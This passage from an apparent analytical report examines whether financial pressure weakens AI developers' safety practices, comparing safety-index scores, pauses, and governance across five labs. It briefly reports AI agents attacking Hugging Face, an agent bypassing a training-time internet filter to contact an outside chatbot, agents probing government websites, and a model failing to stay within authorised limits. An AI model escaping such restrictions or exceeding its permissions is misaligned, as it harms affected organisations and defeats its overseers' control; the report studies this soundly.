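The next table therefore repeats the calculation without the affected domains. It uses the letter grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and in the following edition. Letter grades are less precise than numerical scores, so small differences between the rows mean little.

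| Domains counted | Change at xAI | Change at Meta | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, published scores | −0.52 | +0.22 | −0.74 |
| All six, letter grades | −0.43 | +0.17 | −0.60 |
| Without current harms | −0.52 | +0.32 | −0.84 |
| Without governance and information sharing | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.18 |
| Without any of these three domains | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.43 |

The difference is negative in every row, but in one row it is so small that a few grading steps could account for it. The reviewers' standards may also have shifted. They gave the same version of xAI's safety framework, last updated in August 2025, a D+ in December and a D in July. By July, two of the eight reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had left the panel, and Robert Trager had joined. Because each reviewer grades only some domains, one departure can change a company's average even if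 nobody changes their mind.

The financial changes also came after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. SpaceX's own cash was shrinking until its share sale in June 2026, and Meta's first negative quarter ran from July to September. Meta can therefore be compared with xAI, but its better grade cannot show how a company behaves when money becomes tighter.

Both companies' results have more direct explanations than a change in finances. Meta published a fuller safety framework in April 2026, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. xAI lost marks for Grok's sexualised images and for tests in which one reviewer found "gaping holes". A parent company with more money could have paid for better tests, but the index shows no sign that it did in the first four months, which is little time to build a safety team.

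### OpenAI's pauses and the release it shelved

OpenAI decided to introduce advertising in ChatGPT, as one would expect from a company that needs revenue, but its safety decisions later in 2026 did not fit that expectation.

On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models close to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

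A broader pause followed in September. On 20 September an agent got around a filter restricting its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

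Days later the company shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

OpenAI delayed the product in the same month that it was seeking money from investors, when a company that depends on new funding should be especially reluctant to do so. In spring 2025, when its losses were smaller, it had given outside testers less time with o3 and released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. These cases suggest that OpenAI became more cautious as its finances worsened. But its newer models could also do far more damage, which gave it another reason to be cautious.

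The pauses probably cost less than they seem to have. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, or about $1.7 billion every two weeks, but only part of its work stopped. Chips that are not training a model can also serve paying customers, so a pause in training may save cash in the short term. Shelving a finished model gives up revenue more directly, so it is better evidence that OpenAI would accept a financial loss for safety. The delay to the product line was probably short, though, since Gray Swan included a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its December comparison.

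OpenAI was also not yet close to running out of money, and it might act differently with only a few months of money left.

### Meta's delayed model

In April 2025, when Meta had plenty of spare cash, it released Llama 4 without publishing the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's free cash flow turned negative that quarter.

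Meta's delay is the opposite of what the financial explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful without outside pressure. A company may also delay for commercial reasons that it does not mention. And Meta still had enough money in reserve to wait.

### Whether pauses after incidents say anything about money

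Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training in the same summer, although Anthropic had far more money than it needed for the year and OpenAI was burning cash faster than planned. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

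But both companies paused just after disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Customers, governments and employees expect a response to such an incident, so even a company short of money may have had little choice. In that case, the pauses would show how developers react to embarrassment and little about the effect of their finances.

This reply is largely right about the August pauses. OpenAI shouldn't get credit for a safety decision that it needed to make only because of an earlier failure. A shortage of cash might have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, and the pause afterwards doesn't rule that out.

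The pauses still allow a narrower test of whether a shortage of money weakens precautions. If it does, a poorer company should respond less strongly to a similar incident. OpenAI's response was at least as extensive as Anthropic's, but its incident was also larger. Google and Meta, whose models had entered other organisations' systems through the same contractor, are not known to have paused any training in response. Google says its model stopped on its own, so its cases may have seemed less urgent. The incidents differ too much to support a firm conclusion.

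The reply is weaker in other cases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, although releasing a model with a known fault days after a public pause would have been hard to defend however much cash the company had. Anthropic made both of its February decisions months before the incidents. Those decisions went in opposite directions, which is hard to explain as a simple effect of money.

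### The pledges that four companies weakened

Anthropic was one of four companies, two from each original group, that weakened their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February 2026. Meta and Google DeepMind both updated their frameworks in April 2026, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that they too had gone back on commitments to pause.

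All four companies weakened their pledges, including Alphabet and Meta, which were making large profits throughout, so a difference-in-differences comparison leaves little change that money could explain. The loss-making OpenAI appears to have weakened its pledges first, but this is weak evidence because the dates for Google DeepMind and Meta are only those of their pledges' latest versions, and both may have weakened them earlier.

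The companies also took similar positions on slowing down. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without action from regulators, according to Semafor. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal depended on several other well-funded developers stopping at the same time. Competition explains these positions more easily than a shortage of cash does, since Google DeepMind was not short of cash.

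Competition can also make this method underestimate the effect of a cash shortage. Suppose a shortage leads OpenAI to release models too quickly, which adds 3 lapses per ten releases, and Google hurries to keep up, which adds 2 at Google. (These numbers are invented too.) Subtracting Google's increase from OpenAI's gives an effect of 1, although the shortage caused both increases. If Google's lapses also rose by 3 per ten releases, the estimated effect would be zero, even though OpenAI's shortage caused the trend the two companies share.

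Williams and Freund worried about a similar spread when Anthropic changed its policy, because other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. One of the institute's reviewers later concluded that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But Anthropic's finances were already improving when it dropped the pledge, so this example does not show that a shortage of money caused the problem. Richer companies also created pressure, as when OpenAI reacted to the success of Google's Gemini 3.

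## Founders, ownership and other differences between the companies

The five developers differ in many ways besides money, and each difference can bias the comparison. A difference that makes the cash-constrained companies safer hides any harm done by a shortage of cash, while one that makes them less safe can be mistaken for that harm. Unless another date is given, the AI Safety Index scores below come from the December 2025 edition, in which the cash-constrained companies scored 0.46 points higher on average.

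### What the founders wanted

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and then founded Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Without Anthropic's high score, the cash-constrained group's average lead over Google DeepMind and Meta shrinks from 0.46 to 0.15. If the founders' views explain that score, the comparison could miss a harmful effect of scarce cash, because Anthropic might have scored even higher with more money.

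Google DeepMind's founders had similar worries, which biases the comparison the other way. Hassabis sold the company to Google in 2014 on terms meant to prevent military uses of its technology, according to Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts that his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman pressed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board.

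Elon Musk has also warned about AI for years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he launched xAI the same year. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, called predictions of disaster irresponsible, and he later argued that freely available models would be safer because more people could examine them. The two companies scored about equally badly, xAI at 1.17 and Meta at 1.10, although their founders had said opposite things about the dangers of AI.

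Founders' public statements are therefore a poor measure of how much they care about safety. Inferring their views from their companies' conduct would make it circular to explain that conduct by those views.

A change of leader at a company whose finances stay the same would be more informative. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, after delays to its models and several departures. He became Alphabet's chief scientist and remained chair of DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. If Google's safety record changes noticeably in 2027, the new leadership and Alphabet's negative free cash flow will both be possible reasons.

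### Who controls each company

A founder's views matter more when nobody can overrule the founder. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, created in the company's share sale, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. They own just over a tenth of the company, and each could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in that vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

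Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose share gives its trustees no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders and public shareholders elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October the trust's four members were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

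Voting control protects founders from existing shareholders, but it gives little protection to a company running out of cash, because it does not make new investors buy shares. The Class F share did not exist in 2025, so it cannot explain anything Anthropic did that year.

OpenAI's history shows how weak formal control can be. A nonprofit controls the company, and in November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board took him back within days, after most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and computing supplier. This supports the idea that dependence on investors limits a board with a public mission, although the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not present the dismissal as a dispute over safety. The employees' threat may also have mattered more than Microsoft's money.

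Musk controls roughly 85% of the votes at SpaceX, and most of its shareholders would find it virtually impossible to sue the company, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. In 2025 he said he wanted more control over Tesla, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, he has almost enough control to prevent his removal. The founders of Google and Facebook also gave themselves shares with extra votes before their companies went public.

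Founders therefore control some companies in both groups, and their control can make a company more or less careful. At Meta it probably did harm. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at the annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Here investors wanted more safety, and Zuckerberg's votes allowed him to ignore them.

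Founders without voting control may be unable to block a company's decisions. The safety researcher Alex Turner resigned from Google after failing to stop an agreement with the US Department of War. By his account, as Mowshowitz relays it, the agreement lets the department use Google's models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. The terms on which Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google evidently did not prevent it. Anthropic had refused similar terms and lost business as a result. Alphabet could easily have done without the contract, so a shortage of money does not explain why it accepted.

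### Customers, model weights and regulators

Anthropic appears to earn more from businesses than from individual subscribers, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Business customers demand some kinds of safety, and few of them are teenagers confiding in a chatbot. Anthropic would therefore face fewer cases of harm to users than OpenAI or Meta even if its models were no safer, which again makes the cash-constrained group look better.

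Anthropic has also chosen not to develop models that generate images or video, which rules out a scandal like the one over Grok's sexualised pictures. The company said in its filing that it wanted to keep its computing power for research and safety. If so, scarce resources may have made it safer in this respect by limiting how many products it could offer.

Meta lets anyone download the weights of Llama 4, so users can remove its safeguards and run it where Meta can't monitor them. The other four developers kept the weights of their main models private in mid-2025. Meta's openness probably lowers its safety ratings and therefore the average for the cash-rich group.

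Adjusting the comparison for whether a company publishes its model weights could overcorrect. Meta could afford to give its models away because advertising paid for them, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed to charge for access. To the extent that wealth led Meta to publish its weights, any resulting harm is an effect of having plenty of money. Publication is then a mediator, an intermediate step between wealth and harm, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect that the comparison is supposed to measure.

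Regulatory scrutiny can bias the comparison in both directions. Google and Meta have dealt with regulators for much longer than the other developers, and have large legal departments and a lot to lose. This may make them more careful, which would look like a benefit of cash. But regulators also expose more of their failures. Newer developers are coming under more scrutiny too. Ofcom opened its investigation into X in January 2026, and California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. A company's exposure to regulators seems to depend more on how many people use its products and what has already gone wrong than on how much cash it has.

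### The race between developers

Fear of a competitor can make a rich company hurry as much as a poor one. According to *Book review*, Mallaby's biography recounts that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime", although Hassabis's employer had plenty of cash.

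An invented example shows why racing and a shortage of cash are hard to tell apart. A developer could test a finished model for one more month, which would cut the chance of a $500 million incident from 10% to 4% and reduce the expected loss by $30 million. But a rival might release a similar model during that month and take $1 billion of revenue.

| Situation | Chance that the rival releases first | Weight of a dollar of revenue now | Cost of waiting | Decision |
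|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of cash, no rumour | 2% | 1 | $20 million | Test |
| Plenty of cash, rumour about the rival | 10% | 1 | $100 million | Release |
| Shortage of cash, no rumour | 2% | 2 | $40 million | Release |

The rumour and the shortage lead to the same early release, so an outsider who sees only the release cannot tell which caused it.

The timing of lapses could help show whether racing or scarce cash is the main cause. Racing should produce clusters of lapses in the weeks after a rival's success, at rich and poor companies alike, while scarce cash should produce them when a company's reserves are low or it is about to ask investors for money. The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the racing explanation, because it came weeks after Sergey Brin told Google's staff that the final race had begun, but a handful of cases is too few to establish the main cause.

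This bias also changes direction quickly. Google was trying to catch up in early 2025, so any haste on its part would have made it harder to detect harm from a shortage of cash at its rivals. By the end of that year, Google's Gemini model had put OpenAI into a "code red", according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), and haste at OpenAI could then be mistaken for an effect of its losses. In June 2026 Axios put Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and xAI, and in August investors worried that Google had fallen behind again.

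Racing can also cause the shortage of money, because developers compete partly by building data centres. This spending turned Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow negative. A company that is racing hard may therefore both run short of money and skip tests, even if the shortage didn't cause it to skip them.

### Matched pairs

One way to deal with so many differences is to compare companies that are alike in an important respect. Anthropic and xAI both relied on investors' money and made losses in 2025, but Anthropic scored 1.50 points higher than xAI. Advertising revenue funded AI work at both Google and Meta, but Google DeepMind scored 0.98 points higher than Meta.

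Among the five developers, scores differ by an average of 1.00 point in the four pairs of companies with the same kind of funding, and by 0.76 in the six pairs with different kinds. If the source of funding mattered most, companies with the same kind of funding should have more similar scores.

A better way to learn about the effect of money is to compare companies that are similar in other ways but differ in funding. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are one such pair, because the founders of both were scientists who worried early about the dangers of AI. Anthropic, the poorer of the two, scored 0.59 higher. Meta and xAI are another pair, because each is dominated by a single powerful founder and offers its assistant inside its own social network. xAI scored 0.07 higher, which is practically a tie.

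Neither pair supports the prediction, but the result for Meta and xAI depends on the date. In the July 2026 edition Meta scored 0.67 higher than xAI, which fits the prediction that a richer company should score higher, but by then SpaceX owned xAI, which had not returned the institute's survey. Anyone who chooses pairs after seeing the scores can find one to support almost any conclusion.

### Why a regression cannot separate the differences

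Researchers often use regression to estimate the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. The table compares the companies in 2025 on seven characteristics that could affect safety. Some entries are debatable, especially those about founders and the AI race.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
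| Founders warned early about AI risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founders have dominant voting power | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sells mainly to businesses | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Publishes its main model's weights | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ahead in the race in early 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Offers its assistant inside its own social network | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
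| Index score, December 2025 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 2.31 | 2.67 | 1.17 |

A regression with all seven characteristics has eight unknowns, one for each characteristic and one for the starting level. With only five scores, infinitely many answers fit equally well. Two of the rows are also exact opposites, because Meta is the only company that publishes its main model's weights and the only one whose founder did not warn early about AI risks. No calculation with these companies could show which of those two characteristics matters.

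Using fewer characteristics does not solve the problem. A regression that includes only cash, business customers, open weights and position in the race fits all five scores perfectly, and being cash-rich appears to add 0.91 points. If a researcher replaces position in the race with the social network, the fit is again perfect, but being cash-rich appears to subtract 0.23 points.

The sign changes because the choice of characteristics determines which company is the baseline. When position in the race is included, xAI is the only company with a "no" for all four characteristics, so the estimated effect of cash is Google's score minus xAI's. When the social network replaces position in the race, the estimate is Google's score minus OpenAI's. Because the fit is perfect, there is also no unexplained variation with which to judge the estimate's uncertainty.

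### How founders and investors choose each other

Anthropic's founders wanted to run their own company, and in November 2023 Amodei turned down a proposal to merge with OpenAI. So their views on safety affected both how Anthropic behaved and how it raised money. If founders who care about safety tend to choose independence, the cash-constrained group will include more of their companies, and it will look safer than it would if cash were the only difference between the groups.

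Investors also choose which founders to fund. Those who want quick returns may avoid a founder who talks about pausing, but those who worry about AI may seek one out. Later, a reputation for safety can attract business customers, whose payments end the shortage of money. Anthropic may therefore have become rich partly because it was careful, which would reverse the direction of cause and effect.

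DeepMind's founders also tried to become independent of Google, but failed. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the separation, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree. The pledge would have covered about eight days of the cash that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. If they had succeeded, DeepMind would probably be in the cash-constrained group today, with the same founders and the same views about safety.

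DeepMind is cash-rich partly because Google refused to let it become independent, so its funding is a little more like the result of a natural experiment. But Google also influenced DeepMind's culture, so nobody can know how an independent DeepMind would have behaved.

### Money that flows between the companies

The companies' finances are also linked, though the comparison treats them as separate. After Anthropic's share sale, Google owned 13.7% of the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the sale price of $83 a share, the stake was worth about $150 billion. Google has no vote on Anthropic's decisions, but it gains when Anthropic does well. In one quarter of 2025, Alphabet reported gains of $10.7 billion on its shareholdings, partly because of Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In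 Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Gains from SpaceX had lifted Alphabet's profit earlier that year.

Google also supplies Anthropic with chips and resells its models, although the two companies compete. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

Anthropic's link to xAI is even more direct. Hindustan Times reported that it has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the payments will come to about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is more than the $7.6 billion that SpaceX's whole AI segment earned between July and September.

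If investors lost faith in Anthropic, SpaceX could lose much of its AI revenue, which could leave Anthropic's rival xAI short of money. Statisticians call it interference when a change at one company affects another in the comparison. Like competition, interference can make difference-in-differences underestimate the effect of money. This could happen if Anthropic spent new funds on SpaceX's computers and both Anthropic and xAI became safer as a result.

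### What a weak comparison can still rule out

One might conclude that comparing the five companies is pointless. But even a weak comparison can exclude an effect that is both large and the same at every company. The difference between the groups is the effect of money plus the combined effect of everything else:

difference in scores = effect of being cash-rich + effect of all other differences

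The cash-rich companies scored 0.46 points lower than the cash-constrained ones. If having plenty of cash added one point to a company's score, the other differences between the groups would have to give the cash-constrained companies a 1.46-point advantage, which is almost as large as the gap between Anthropic and xAI. An advantage that large is hard to believe when the cash-constrained group includes xAI, whose other characteristics seem to have lowered its score.

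Anthropic scored 2.67 out of a possible 4.3 while it was burning cash, so ending its shortage of money could have added at most 1.63 points.

The comparison cannot rule out a small effect. If plenty of cash raised a company's score by 10%, about as much as the cash shocks changed injury rates in other industries, the cash-rich average would rise by only about 0.15 points, or half a grading step. The comparison also cannot rule out a large effect at one company. A shortage might do serious harm at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, whose founders might protect safety work whatever they had to give up.

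### Designs that would do better

An event study compares outcomes before and after a sudden change. Researchers could list every model released in the six months before and after a funding shock, count the lapses per release, and compare the results with those of developers the shock did not affect. They should publish the rules for counting lapses in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

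The funding shock must come from outside the company. OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock-market listing would be a bad choice, because Altman made it after the attack on Hugging Face. A safety failure may therefore have delayed the money, rather than resulted from a lack of it. The fall in technology shares in autumn 2026 would be better. The Nasdaq lost more than 11% between early October and 19 November, which matters more to a company seeking investors, as OpenAI was, than to Alphabet. But share prices fell partly over fears of stricter AI regulation, and those fears could also change how carefully developers behave.

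Comparing more companies would help, but a study would need about 45 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in index scores. This estimate assumes a standard deviation of about 0.85, as in the July 2026 edition. There are fewer than 90 frontier developers, so researchers would have to include smaller developers or follow the same companies through many releases.

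A real experiment would be possible with smaller developers. A foundation could offer free computing power for safety tests and choose the recipients by lottery. If the recipients then tested their models more thoroughly than the other applicants did, a lack of resources must have been holding them back. The same grant would make little difference to a company that spends billions of dollars a month.

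A comparison also needs to measure outcomes the same way at every company. One independent organisation could run the same tests on every major model, with the same access and the same number of days before release, and publish every result. Outsiders rarely see how many tests a company planned, how many it shortened or skipped, or what reason its managers gave at the time, but evaluators working inside each company could record this. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators, but a comparison would need them at all five developers, with the same right to publish their findings.
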